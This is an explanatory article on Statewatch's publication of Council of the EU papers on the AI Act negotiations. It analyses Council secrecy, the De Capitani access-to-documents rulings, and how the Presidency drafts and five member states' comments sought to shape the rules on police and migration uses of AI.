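# Statewatch's publication of leaked and released Council documents on the EU AI Act

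## How the Council negotiates in private and how Statewatch publishes its papers

Statewatch is a London charity that researches civil liberties in Europe, chiefly policing, surveillance, borders and official secrecy. Tony Bunyan and others from several European countries founded it in 1991, before the Maastricht Treaty brought in new EU institutions and policies. It has relied on official papers from the start. It filed hundreds of requests for them with the Council of the EU, where ministers and officials of the member states negotiate laws and adopt them jointly with the European Parliament. By 1998 it had also taken eight complaints about Council secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. It received some papers informally.

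In 2021 and 2022 Statewatch published about twenty Council papers on the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI, while governments were still negotiating the text. The Council itself had released the largest group of these papers in response to formal requests, so at most part of the collection was leaked.

### The law under negotiation

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. Article 5 banned outright manipulating people's behaviour, exploiting their vulnerabilities, and social scoring. It also banned police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as live facial recognition, except to find victims, avert grave threats or pursue suspects of listed crimes. An annex listed high-risk uses, which were allowed if providers and users met duties such as testing, documentation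 and registration. Statewatch reported in *Council sets the scene to weaken proposed safeguards* (2021) that this list covered much police technology, including polygraphs, crime prediction and tools for judging the reliability of evidence. Most other uses carried no new obligations, as the consultancy Grayling explained in its *Policy brief on the state of play of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, although the proposal also included some transparency duties. A government that wanted fewer limits on police use of AI could therefore try to widen the exceptions to the biometric identification ban, shorten the high-risk list or lighten the duties attached to it.

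The Council agreed its position, the "general approach", on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators from both institutions then met with the Commission in closed sessions known as trilogues. At the third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October 2023, they approved the requirements for high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act'—negotiators from EU Council and European Parliament agree on requirements*. They reached a political deal that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The papers discussed here all date from before December 2022, while the Council was still working out its position.

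### From working party to trilogue

Most of the drafting took place in the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, a group of national officials usually known as the Telecom working party. The member state holding the six-month Presidency chairs the Council's meetings and writes its drafts. The Commission explains each batch of articles, governments send written comments, and the Presidency circulates a compromise text, on which the officials comment again.

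The French Presidency described the early rounds of negotiation in a progress report to ministers, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2022). Slovenia presented a first partial compromise, on Articles 1 to 7, on 30 November 2021. France then worked through Articles 8 to 85 in stages, at nine meetings between January and May 2022. Justice and home affairs experts joined a tenth meeting, on 7 April, to discuss the policing provisions. Czechia took over the Presidency in July and had reached a fourth compromise text by October, according to the introduction to that draft (Council of the EU, 2022).

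Once the working party has a text it can accept, the file goes to the Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper), where the member states' ambassadors to the EU sit, and then to ministers. Outside this route, justice and home affairs ministers also discussed the AI Act in June 2021, and the Council's committees on internal security and on police and judicial cooperation had their own papers on it. Trilogues follow the general approach, and Parliament and Council usually adopt the text agreed in them without substantial change.

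The public can read the Commission's proposal at the start of this process and the general approach at the end, but most papers in between are marked LIMITE on the front page. The Council of the EU (2018), in its guidelines on internal documents, calls this a "distribution marking, and not a classification level". Officials may share a LIMITE paper within the EU institutions and national administrations. Each government decides who at home needs to see it, though the Council of the EU reminds them that confidentiality still applies. Parliaments can receive these papers too. The Austrian Parliament's record for *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) shows that the third Czech draft arrived on 23 September 2022, the date on the draft's cover.

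Council staff may not give such a paper to the press or the public without authorisation. EUobserver, a Brussels news site, reported that the Dutch parliament's lawyer thought this rule violated EU law on access to documents because it makes secrecy the default. The restriction is tighter for working papers, which have WK numbers and often contain one government's comments. The cover of Portugal's submission, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), limits distribution to "a specific community of recipients".

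### The right to ask

Anyone living in the EU can still request a LIMITE paper under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents. The Council has 15 working days to reply, which it can extend, and applicants can ask it to reconsider a refusal. While a decision is pending, such as one on a draft law, Article 4(3) requires an institution to refuse access if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest favours release.

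It was unclear how far that exception covered working-party papers until Emilio De Capitani took the Council to court. In October 2020 he had asked for papers on a bill about the tax transparency of multinational companies. The Council gave him seven and withheld seven, including four tables of governments' proposed amendments and an invitation to a meeting. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the refusal in *De Capitani v Council* (2023). It was the first time the court had examined access to working-party papers on a pending law, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023).

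The Council argued that the papers contained free and frank discussions between governments, and that releasing them during the talks would damage the mutual confidence on which working groups depend and make agreement less likely. It also alluded to public pressure. The argument has some merit, because an official who expects to read about a tentative concession in next week's newspaper may well stop making such concessions, or make them only outside meetings.

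The General Court answered that the Council had produced no tangible evidence of such harm, so the risk was hypothetical. It reasoned that governments state positions in working groups knowing that those positions may change, and that later disclosure does not by itself undermine their cooperation. Lawmakers must answer to the public for what they propose. Outside pressure can justify a refusal only if the institution proves that it is real and would foreseeably and substantially affect the decision. The Council could not dismiss the papers as "technical" either, since delegates speak under a mandate from their governments. Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden intervened on De Capitani's side, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that governments as a body depend on this confidentiality.

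The judgment fell short of granting a right to read drafts. De Capitani had also argued that the exception no longer applied to legislative papers at all, but the court rejected this. He told Agence Europe that he had "mixed feelings" because "access will still have to be requested" (*EU Council must grant access on request to documents drawn up*).

The General Court ruled on another Council refusal in *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025), this time to release two compilations of governments' comments on migration laws. The Council had a better argument in this case, that the comments would expose trade-offs and weaken its negotiating position with the Parliament. France added that they listed some governments' "red lines". The court annulled this refusal too, finding the Council's reasoning general and abstract. It declined to weigh France's more detailed reasons because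 the Council had not included them in its decision. It also held that an applicant who obtains papers cannot use an access request to make the Council publish them in its register. De Capitani has appealed. Both judgments faulted the Council for not supporting its reasons, so a refusal backed by specific evidence might still survive. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman asks Council and Commission to improve compliance with EU case law* (2024) suggests that the first ruling had not changed practice enough.

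The court delivered its judgment on 25 January 2023, seven weeks after the Council had adopted its general approach on the AI Act.

### What Statewatch published, and when

The table lists the main papers in order of publication. "None" in the fourth column means Statewatch did not say how it obtained the paper.

| Council number | Date and kind of paper | Meeting or draft concerned | Origin stated | Published |
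|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8515/21 | 12 May 2021, Presidency discussion paper | Justice and home affairs ministers, 7–8 June 2021 | None | May 2021 |
| 9096/21 | 31 May 2021, final version of the same paper | Same meeting | None | 8 June 2021 |
| 11368/21 and 13329/21 | 8 September and 29 October 2021, Presidency note on justice and report on a police workshop | Committee on police and judicial cooperation (date not given); workshop of 30 September 2021 | Access request | 26 January 2022 |
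| WK 6771, 10399, 11117, 12097 and 12805/2021, and one unnumbered | 20 May to 26 October 2021 (one undated), Commission presentations | Internal security committee, 19 May 2021, for the first; not given for the others | Access request | 26 January 2022 |
| WK 13173, 13176, 13185, 13191 and 13348/2021 | 3 and 8 November 2021, comments of five governments | Compromise texts from 30 November 2021 onward | Access request | 26 January 2022 |
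| 5293/22 | 13 January 2022, compromise text on Articles 8–15 and Annex IV | Telecom working party, 18 January 2022 | None | 28 January 2022 |
| 7052/22 | 4 April 2022, redraft of justice and home affairs provisions | Telecom working party with justice and home affairs experts, 7 April 2022 | None; EurActiv had reported it first | 7 April 2022 |
| Not given | 15 June 2022, consolidated compromise text | Telecom working party, 17 June 2022 | None | 16 June 2022 |
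| 12549/22 | 23 September 2022, third Czech compromise text (second part) | Telecom working party, 29 September 2022 | Not known | Not known |

Only the thirteen papers of January 2022 have a stated origin. Statewatch (2022) said in its newsletter that it had received them in response to access requests to the Council. On the web page itself, Statewatch explicitly gave this origin only for the Commission's presentations, so the newsletter is the better source for where the five governments' comments came from.

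The news site EurActiv revealed the April 2022 redraft, and Statewatch published the full text with *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence*, which credited EurActiv. A three-day-old LIMITE paper is unlikely to have come through the access procedure. Somebody with a copy probably leaked it to EurActiv, but Statewatch did not say where its own copy came from.

The origin of the remaining papers is undisclosed, and their timing reveals little about it. Statewatch's page on the consolidated version of the Presidency's compromise text went up one day after the French Presidency circulated the document, which almost rules out a formal request. The January compromise text appeared 11 working days after its date, a delay that a prompt reply from the Council could just about explain. Statewatch was also not always the only source for a draft. The think tank Open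 Future described the new Czech proposal in *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) on the same day the proposal was dated, and Agence Europe covered it in *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action* (2022) three days before the meeting.

The January draft, 5293/22, contains the core duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. According to the cover note quoted by Statewatch (2022), the French Presidency marked its additions in bold and struck out its deletions. Readers could therefore see how the Commission's wording had changed, but the markings do not identify the government behind any change. In its later progress report, the Council of the EU explained that France had made many of these duties less burdensome. Providers would have to address only those development risks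 on which they could take reasonable and realistic measures, and the text now stated that some requirements, such as accuracy and data minimisation, could conflict.

The June text is the only paper in the table that contains the whole Act. Its latest amendments mostly concerned recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), fines, and regulatory sandboxes (in which companies test AI under official supervision). France also withdrew a new legal basis for collecting personal data because it feared that a court might find it incompatible with EU data protection law. The summary that Statewatch printed calls the sandboxes "airlocks" in places, presumably a literal translation from French. Anyone citing it should check the wording against the official English text.

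How soon Statewatch published a paper depended largely on how it had obtained it. It published the April text three days after its date and the June text one day after. The papers it had requested were far older when they appeared. The governments' comments were 79 to 84 days old, the earliest September papers about twenty weeks, and the presentation of May 2021 more than eight months. The request procedure explains part of the delay. The Council has 15 working days to answer a request, but the Presidency circulated the four compromise texts of 2022 between two and six days before the meetings that discussed them. In 2025 the Council took 17 working days on average, and 30 more when an applicant asked it to reconsider, according to the draft of its *Council Annual Report on Access to Documents* (2026). Until 2025 it also disclosed the existence of WK papers only in lists that it usually issued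 twice a year, so an applicant in 2021 might not have known what to ask for.

An access request could not realistically deliver a compromise text before its first discussion. Only papers that arrived by a faster route could affect a particular meeting, and even those left readers little time. The first discussion paper, 8515/21, was public at least a week before ministers met, and the June text was public a day before its meeting. Statewatch posted the April draft on 7 April, the day the experts met. Most delegates would have had their instructions by then, although EurActiv's earlier report had given campaigners a little more time.

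A paper published too late for one meeting could still be useful, because the Council discussed the same articles for months. In the 2023 case, the General Court applied a more lenient test of timeliness: whether disclosure came before the Council fixed its negotiating position. Every paper in the table with a known publication date meets that test, the slowest to be published by more than ten months. By late January 2022, for example, Slovenia had already used the governments' comments of November 2021 for its draft of Articles 1 to 7, and the working party had discussed the French draft of Articles 8 to 15. But the French texts on Articles 16 onward and the April redraft of the policing provisions were still to come.

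The Council has since put some papers from the same round on its own website, including Denmark's comments (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). For papers like these, Statewatch mainly gave readers earlier access.

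## What the Presidency's papers and draft texts showed about policing and migration

Three weeks after the Commission published its proposal, Portugal, which then held the Presidency, raised doubts about it in a discussion paper for justice and home affairs ministers (8515/21). France and Czechia later drafted provisions based on similar doubts, and some of their wording is in the Act today. The comparisons below use the adopted text, Regulation 2024/1689, which the Council of the EU issued in May 2024, and the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

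### Portugal's doubts, May and June 2021

Portugal asked ministers to consider whether it was proportionate to ban police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public, "especially when uses for other purposes are not considered as problematic", according to the text Statewatch published. The proposal did treat police differently, since the AI Act itself would have let a private company use the same kind of system if it met the high-risk duties. Governments could also have removed that difference by banning private use, but Portugal was not moving toward that. It concluded that safeguards should be balanced with the ability of police to use and develop AI. The adopted ban still covers only law enforcement.

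Portugal also worried about the high-risk list, which would cover systems at the EU's own agencies, such as crime analytics at Europol and border security tools at Frontex. It suggested that duties on so many police systems might discourage private companies from developing them. The adopted list omits crime analytics and deep-fake detection, which were both in the proposal, but still includes polygraphs and profiling.

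By 31 May Portugal had reworded this passage for the final version, 9096/21, which Statewatch's *Council Presidency discussion paper on artificial intelligence and internal security* (2021) quotes. Portugal now expressed concern for tools developed by public bodies as well as private ones. It proposed that the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, a network of innovation labs hosted by Europol, discuss the matter with industry. It also asked ministers to consider the Regulation's benefits, notably public trust in police AI. The revision broadened the complaint but made the paragraph more balanced overall. The wording does not show who wanted either change.

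Several governments, which Portugal did not name, had argued that whether a system counted as a serious risk should not depend only on its sector and application. They wanted regulators to consider the likelihood and severity of harm too. The Act partly adopts this approach. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, unless the system profiles people.

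The Act became stricter on existing technology than the proposal Portugal described. The proposal would have exempted high-risk systems that police were already using when the law began to apply. It would also have exempted existing AI components of the large databases run by eu-LISA, the EU's IT agency for borders and policing, unless they changed significantly. Article 111 requires the database components to comply by the end of 2030, and other high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. The 2026 amendments kept both deadlines but, for the uses listed in Annex III, moved the cut-off for an "existing" system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A police force that starts using a high-risk system in autumn 2027 will therefore have until August 2030 to make it comply, unless its design changes significantly.

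### France's redraft, April 2022

After asking questions, France proposed wording in document 7052/22, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022). As in the January draft, bold and strike-through show changes to the Commission's text. Underlining marks changes since Slovenia's draft of November 2021.

According to the EurActiv report quoted by Statewatch, the draft changed the list of purposes for which police could use live facial recognition. It deleted the word "imminent" from the description of threats, removed the example of missing children, and added infrastructure. Readers need the PDF to see these changes, because plain-text copies lose the formatting and run old and new words together. Such a copy reads "a specific and substantial and imminent threat to the critical infrastructure", as though the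 threat must still be imminent. Without "imminent", police could have used the technology against a serious threat that was still far off. Removing the example of missing children mattered less, since the words before it already covered any potential victim of crime.

EurActiv and Statewatch presented these as French changes, which may be wrong. France's own summary of its changes to Article 5 does not mention infrastructure or imminence, so France probably inherited both from Slovenia.

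The summary mentions a wider range of offences. The Commission would have let police look for people suspected of crimes in the 32 categories on the European arrest warrant list, if the crime carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. France added "other specific offences" with a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law. The addition did not list these offences, so its scope would have depended on each country's sentencing rules. A government would still have had to name the offences in its own law before police could rely on them.

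Article 5(1)(h) of the adopted Act is narrower than both versions. Police may use real-time identification to find suspects only for the 16 kinds of offence in Annex II, and only where the maximum sentence is at least four years. A threat to life or physical safety must again be imminent. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, infrastructure appears only in Recital 33, which covers it only where its disruption would itself put people in imminent danger. The one extension that remained lets police also use the technology to find people who have a sentence to serve. The 2026 amendments added bans to Article 5 on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material, but did not change the ban on real-time identification.

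France's new Article 5(4a) would have lifted the ban where the law authorised police to check a person's identity in a public space and the person refused or was unable to identify themselves. France put the paragraph in square brackets to mark it as delicate and in need of more discussion. It did not become an article. Instead, Recital 33 now states that authorities may use information systems to identify such a person during a check without prior authorisation under the Act. The recital also covers border, immigration and asylum authorities, whereas France had mentioned only law enforcement. A recital cannot create an exception by itself, so the provision has less legal force than France's paragraph would have had. The practical difference may be small, because the Act defines remote identification as identifying people "without their active involvement", and a face-to-face check may fall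 outside that definition anyway.

Another French addition, Article 47(1a), entered the final Act almost word for word. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission had proposed that a supervisory authority could waive this temporarily for exceptional reasons. France proposed letting police start using a system in an emergency and request the waiver during or after use, stopping at once if the authority refused. Article 46(2) of the Act gives them that power and extends it to civil protection authorities. It also requires them to discard all results if the authority refuses, which the French draft did not. The 2026 amendments did not change the article.

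France's paper had other consequences for policing that attracted less notice. The table uses the draft's article numbers on the left.

| Provision in 7052/22 | Wording put to governments | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3), scope | Exempt AI for military or national security purposes, with the word "exclusively" in brackets | Exemption kept, and so is "exclusively" |
| Article 3(38), identification after the event | Delete the definition as unused | Definition kept; Article 26(10) requires authorisation when police search for a particular suspect or convict |
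| Article 14(5), checking a biometric match | Two people must confirm it "separately"; the user may be one of them | Kept, but EU or national law may waive it for police and migration authorities as disproportionate |
| Article 47(3)–(5), waivers | Delete the procedure by which other countries and the Commission can object | Procedure restored in Article 46 |
| Article 52(2a), emotion recognition | No duty to inform people exposed to it in criminal investigations | Kept in Article 50(3), with safeguards |
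| Article 63(5), supervision | List the bodies that supervise police ahead of data protection authorities | Article 74(8) requires a data protection authority or a body meeting the same conditions |

The bracketed word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) was important because, without it, an agency might have argued that a system used for both national security and ordinary policing was outside the Act altogether.

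For migration, Annex III, point 7 of the draft listed four high-risk uses by public authorities:

- polygraphs and similar tools, or tools to detect a person's emotional state;
- assessing the security, irregular immigration or health risk posed by someone entering or already in a member state;
- verifying travel documents and supporting papers;
- helping to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and related complaints.

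France shortened the item on documents, reasoning that verifying authenticity already included spotting forgeries. The adopted list omits that item and includes a new one on detecting, recognising or identifying people in migration and border control, "with the exception of the verification of travel documents". Emotion recognition has moved to the general heading on biometrics and remains high-risk.

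France wrote that it had redrafted the text based on member states' written comments, but it did not say which states' comments it had used. A Presidency may propose a clause because it wants the clause itself, because several other governments want it, or to find out how many would oppose it. The draft is therefore firm evidence only of what France was willing to propose to the other governments.

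### What the draft did to the public register

The Commission had proposed a public EU database in which providers would register high-risk systems. According to the summary Statewatch published with the French paper, the Presidency wanted to exclude law enforcement, migration and asylum systems from the database, but the paper does not support this.

Annex VIII of the draft lists twelve items for the register. France added to item 5, which covers a system's intended purpose, that entries for police and migration systems should leave out "the specific context and conditions of use". Item 11 withheld the instructions for use for the same systems, but that limit was already in the Commission's proposal. The other items still applied. The public could still have seen who provided a system, its trade name, its general purpose, whether it was still in service, its certificate and the countries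 where it was available. A journalist could have learned that a company was selling a profiling tool to police in a particular country, but not when officers used it.

The mistake is understandable, because France's explanatory note describes the change to item 5 as an exception for these systems regarding the information to be provided at registration. Someone who read the note without the annex could take that for an exception from registration itself. Statewatch had posted the whole document, so readers could compare the note with the annex and correct the summary, which they could not have done from a news report alone.

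The adopted Act makes less information public than the French draft would have. Under Article 49(4), providers and public authorities register police, migration and border systems in a "secure non-public section" of the database, which only the Commission and the competent supervisory authorities can read. The entries also omit the description of the system's data and operating logic, the certificate and the declaration of conformity. For the public, the outcome is close to what Statewatch had wrongly reported in 2022.

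The 2026 amendments left Article 49 unchanged but shortened one kind of entry. A provider that decides under Article 6(3) that a listed system is not high-risk must still register it, but no longer has to name the countries where the system is available or summarise the reasons for its decision. The restricted section had never required that summary. The amendments also require equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights to go through the market surveillance authority when they use the Act to obtain documents about AI systems. These bodies keep any power that other laws give them to ask the operator directly.

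The amendments postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, until December 2027, but they did not postpone registration, which has applied since 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, authorities must already register systems in a category whose defining rules do not yet apply.

### Czechia and "sensitive operational data"

In September 2022 Czechia proposed a different way of limiting what police must disclose. Its third compromise text kept the reporting duties but exempted "sensitive operational data" from them in six articles, as Statewatch reported in *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology*.

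| Czech draft | Duty that would not cover the data | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 29(4) | Users warn providers or distributors of risks they find in a system | Exemption kept, Article 26(5) |
| Article 47(2) | Supervisors tell the Commission when they waive the conformity assessment | Exemption kept, Article 46(3) |
| Article 53(5) | National authorities publish annual reports on regulatory sandboxes | Exemption gone, Article 57(16) |
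| Article 54(1)(j) | Publication of a short summary of a sandbox project | Exemption kept, Article 59(1)(j) |
| Article 61(2) | Providers monitor how a system performs once it is in use | Exemption kept, Article 72(2) |
| Article 70(2) | Authorities exchange information with one another | Exemption kept, Article 78(3) |

Some of this is defensible, because a police force that reports a fault in a facial recognition system should not have to send the supplier the names of people under investigation. But the duties in Articles 29 and 61 exist so that providers learn when their systems go wrong, and faults in police systems may be hard to describe without operational detail. A broad reading of the exemption could leave a provider unaware that its product was misidentifying people.

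Statewatch therefore asked whether the term covered only the data or also the algorithms and systems that used them. Article 3(38) of the Act partly answers this by limiting the term to operational data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences, and only where disclosure "could jeopardise the integrity of criminal proceedings".

The definition does not mention algorithms. The word "data" suggests that it excludes software, but a watchlist or the threshold at which a system reports a match could be argued to fall on either side. The definition also does not fit every article that uses it. Articles 59 and 78 apply the exemption to immigration and asylum authorities, but most asylum files have nothing to do with a criminal offence, so under the definition's wording those authorities should rarely be able to rely on it. In practice, the authority holding the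 information will usually be the first to judge whether the exemption applies.

The Act also uses the term "sensitive operational data" outside the six articles where it appeared in the Czech draft. It excludes such data from the annual reports on real-time biometric identification and from those users must submit on identification after the event. Parliament and Council left the term's definition unchanged in 2026.

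### A new paper on migration, 2026

Statewatch also hosts a later LIMITE paper from the Presidency, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence in Migration, Asylum and Border Management* (2026). This paper, 7052/26, is unrelated to the French paper, 7052/22, despite the similar number. It is dated 13 March 2026, when Cyprus held the Presidency, as Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* indicates. Cyprus wrote it for the Strategic Committee on Immigration, Frontiers and Asylum, a group of senior national officials.

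By then the Act was in force, and Cyprus mainly wanted to get AI into use. It described national projects to analyse migration trends, check identity and travel documents, find risk indicators in migration data and organise asylum case files. It called for continued EU funding, but said that humans must always make the decisions in asylum procedures and noted that EU data protection law also requires this.

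Cyprus put three questions to the delegations. It asked what made it hard to develop or deploy AI in migration and border management, and how countries and the EU could cooperate better on tools that comply with the law. It also asked which areas should have priority, and whether any should be exempt from the use of AI. With that last point, Cyprus invited governments to suggest limits, whereas Portugal had asked in its 2021 paper whether the proposed limits on police were too strict.

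The Commission was finishing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, including the migration uses in Annex III. Cyprus wanted the guidelines to reflect the experience of national authorities and to avoid "any unintended burdens on practitioners". A narrow reading of Annex III in the guidelines could spare authorities some of the duties that Portugal had worried about five years earlier, without any change to the law. Cyprus did not say which reading it preferred or name the countries running the projects.

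## What individual governments asked for in their written comments

The five comment papers of November 2021 each carry the name of one government: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Portugal or Slovakia. This makes them more useful for finding out who wanted a particular clause than the Presidency's drafts, which do not show it. All five governments filled in the same form, which set out Articles 1 to 29 and the first four annexes of the Commission's proposal, with one column for new wording and another for remarks. Comments were due by 26 October 2021.

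Three of the five governments asked for exemptions and tougher bans in the same paper. Slovakia mostly wanted stricter rules, and Portugal's comments on the law's scope were about research rather than security.

| Government | Looser rules | Stricter or clearer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Remove evidence assessment and, apparently, three other police and migration uses from the high-risk list (Annex III, points 6 and 7) | Restrict live identification by companies too (new Article 5a); limit other biometric techniques (5b); require an independent check before decisions (5c) |
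| Belgium | Exempt national security (Article 2(3)); define high-risk police and migration uses more narrowly (Annex III, points 6 and 7) | Ban live recognition more generally (Article 5(1)(d)); clarify what counts as high-risk (Article 6) |
| Bulgaria | Exempt public security (Article 2(3)) | Extend the social scoring ban beyond public authorities (Article 5(1)(c)); ensure equal protection when private bodies use live identification (5(1)(d)) |
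| Portugal | Exempt internal research and development (Article 2(1)) | Cover automated decisions on credit, benefits and insurance in the transparency rules (Article 1); allow for new high-risk areas (Article 7) |
| Slovakia | Possibly, a separate regime for prisons (Article 3(40)) | Consider a temporary ban on live identification by police, and restrict private operators too (Article 5(1)(d)); examine the exemption for foreign authorities (2(4)) |

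A blank cell on the form is weak evidence that a government agreed. Slovakia entered a general scrutiny reservation, which leaves a government free to object later. It explained in WK 13173/2021, a paper the Council of the EU circulated, that the short deadline and the number of articles had prevented it from drafting amendments. Bulgaria called its remarks "initial" and promised more later in the negotiations.

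In May 2021, while Portugal held the Presidency, it asked ministers in a paper whether the ban on live identification by police was proportionate. Yet its own comments six months later, which the Council of the EU circulated as WK 13348/2021, left every row of Article 5 blank. Portugal may have made its case orally or through its justice officials, or it may have written the Presidency paper to reflect other governments' concerns.

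### Live identification in public places

The Commission's ban covered police but not private companies. The four governments that commented on the ban wanted broader protection.

Slovakia went furthest, asking the Council to consider a moratorium, "a temporary complete ban", on real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces, because it doubted that authorities could yet enforce the rules effectively. It also wanted Article 5(1)(d) to cover emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as sex or ethnic origin, because it considered both technologies very intrusive and not reliable enough. It suggested extending the definition of a "publicly accessible space" to virtual places because people now interact so much on digital platforms.

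Slovakia saw no legitimate reason to leave private operators out of the ban. It pointed out that public authorities could obtain from companies results that they could not lawfully produce themselves. The proposal's definitions support this concern, because they limited "law enforcement" to activities by law enforcement authorities, including other bodies given such powers by law. A shopping centre that ran live facial recognition for its own purposes and passed a match to the police would apparently have been outside the ban.

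Bulgaria made a milder request in WK 13176/2021, which would not have created a new ban. It asked for a recital listing the other laws that applied to private bodies if they could use live identification, so that people had the same level of protection. Bulgaria was firmer about social scoring, arguing that if the risk was high, "it does not matter who the subject is". Austria and Slovakia also wanted the social scoring ban to cover private bodies, and the adopted Act does cover them.

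Belgium's comments, which the Council of the EU circulated as WK 13185/2021, cited the EU's data protection authorities in support of "a more general ban" on automated recognition of human features in public. But Belgium doubted whether a ban on police use with a system of exceptions would work. It suggested considering a list of "sufficient and concretely defined exceptions under realistic conditions", particularly for law enforcement. A broad ban with generous exceptions for police could meet both requests. Belgium offered no wording, so its comments do not show how much freedom it wanted police to have.

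Austria did offer wording. According to its comments in WK 13191/2021, circulated by the Council of the EU, it was unclear why the ban covered only law enforcement, since private use was equally intrusive and "should generally be prohibited". Austria proposed moving live identification out of Article 5 into a new title on restricted practices. Its Article 5a would have limited everyone, public or private, to a closed list of purposes:

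- purposes to which the people identified had explicitly consented;
- certain purposes, such as research, for which EU data protection law already allows the use of sensitive data;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- the law enforcement purposes in the Commission's text, with one change.

Austria's change would have loosened the limits on police. The Commission had required an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or an imminent threat of a terrorist attack. Austria added "public security, in particular" before life and physical safety, so a threat to public security might have been enough even if nobody was in physical danger.

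It is less certain that the migration purpose was another concession. The Commission's ban covered border authorities only when they were doing police work, so they could otherwise have used live identification if they met the high-risk duties. Austria would have allowed this only where strictly necessary. It also added the migration purpose to the paragraphs on safeguards and prior authorisation by a court or independent authority. But parts of those paragraphs still referred to use "for the purpose of law enforcement", so it is unclear whether an ordinary border check would have needed authorisation. Austria's text also set no threshold for migration comparable to the specific threat required for police use.

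Austria also wanted to redefine "real-time", and proposed a definition based on continuous or large-scale use. Under Article 5, it objected that searching stored footage was about as intrusive as live identification. Under Article 3(37), however, it suggested that a search limited to one past incident, such as a crime caught on camera, might not need equally strict rules. The two remarks are compatible if the rules depend on the scale of the surveillance rather than the delay before identification. Under Austria's definition, police could have searched the footage of a single robbery under lighter rules, while searching a whole city's stored recordings would have counted as real-time identification.

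Austria proposed two further articles. Article 5b would have limited emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and other biometric identification to listed purposes. Police and migration authorities could have used them where this was proportionate and subject to safeguards. Article 5c would have barred any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person unless the user had verified the system's output by independent means. Austria considered this necessary because the existing data protection rule on automated decisions applies only where no human is meaningfully involved. Without Article 5c, neither law might cover a decision in which an officer simply approves whatever the system suggests.

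### Police tools on the high-risk list

Austria and Belgium were much less strict about the list of high-risk police uses in Annex III, point 6. Austria asked to delete point 6(d), on tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, because it would be "disadvantageous for the work of law enforcement authorities". Its two examples were software that combines laser scans of a crime scene into a 3D model and a search for matching shoe prints from different crime scenes. These uses are relatively harmless, and it is debatable whether they evaluate the reliability of evidence at all. Austria could have asked for a narrower definition that excluded them, because deleting the whole item would also have taken tools that judge the credibility of witness statements off the high-risk list.

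Austria objected more strongly to point 6(g), on crime analytics. It wrote that police would no longer be able to visualise offenders' preferences over time, identify geographical priorities or work out which crimes belonged to a series. This overstates the effect of the proposal, which would have allowed all of these uses. Austria may have meant that the duties for high-risk systems would make them impractical, but it did not estimate the cost.

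In the same passage, Austria said its police had used predictive policing against burglary for seven years, with annual evaluations, and that the system was "now implemented fully automatically". Austria described it as forecasting crime by time and place. Point 6(g) covered only analytics "regarding natural persons", so such a system might not have been on the list anyway.

Austria's other example was financial investigations, in which police have to analyse terabytes of data. It insisted that such analysis did not lead to problematic profiling. It left blank the items on individual risk assessment, polygraphs, deep-fake detection, profiling, and crime prediction based on profiling.

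Belgium argued that the high-risk label was "exaggerated or even inappropriate" for some uses, but it did not ask to delete any item. It said regulators should compare each tool with what police do without it. For example, it said an AI system might detect deep fakes better than a human expert. Police already label known offenders as violent or likely to carry firearms so that officers know what to expect, and Belgium admitted that the human judgements behind those labels were not always consistent. It worried that police would abandon established methods, including geographic profiling and simple risk scores for domestic violence, to avoid the paperwork.

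Comparing the tool with human practice is reasonable, since unaided officers also make mistakes. But the comparison requires knowing how accurate the tool is and for whom, which the testing and documentation duties would help establish. A tool that is more accurate than officers on average can still do serious harm when it wrongly rates a violent partner as low-risk. Belgium's concern about paperwork is most persuasive for simple rule-based scores, which an officer can check by hand.

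Belgium also complained that the proposal did not specifically address remedies against decisions made with the help of AI. It asked whether a reportable "serious incident" should include a system merging the files of two people, such as twins with the same name and similar biometrics, because the victims could lose their records and social security rights.

Bulgaria and Slovakia left point 6 blank. Bulgaria wanted to narrow some high-risk categories that concerned schools and employers. Slovakia wanted the Council to consider adding uses to the list, including insurance, journalism and the selection of online content.

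### Migration and border control

Austria's strongest objection was to classifying systems that check travel documents as high-risk under point 7(c). It called this "a red line from AT's perspective", arguing that the administrative burden would reduce or even eliminate the benefit of using them. It gave the same reasoning for point 7(d), which covers systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

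In both cases Austria noted that "future use cannot be ruled out", which suggests that it was not yet using such systems and wanted to keep the option open, without experience of what compliance would involve. Austria did not distinguish between the two uses, although they carry different risks. An official can re-examine a passport that software wrongly flags as forged, but a bad summary of an asylum claim may influence the decision without the official or the applicant noticing.

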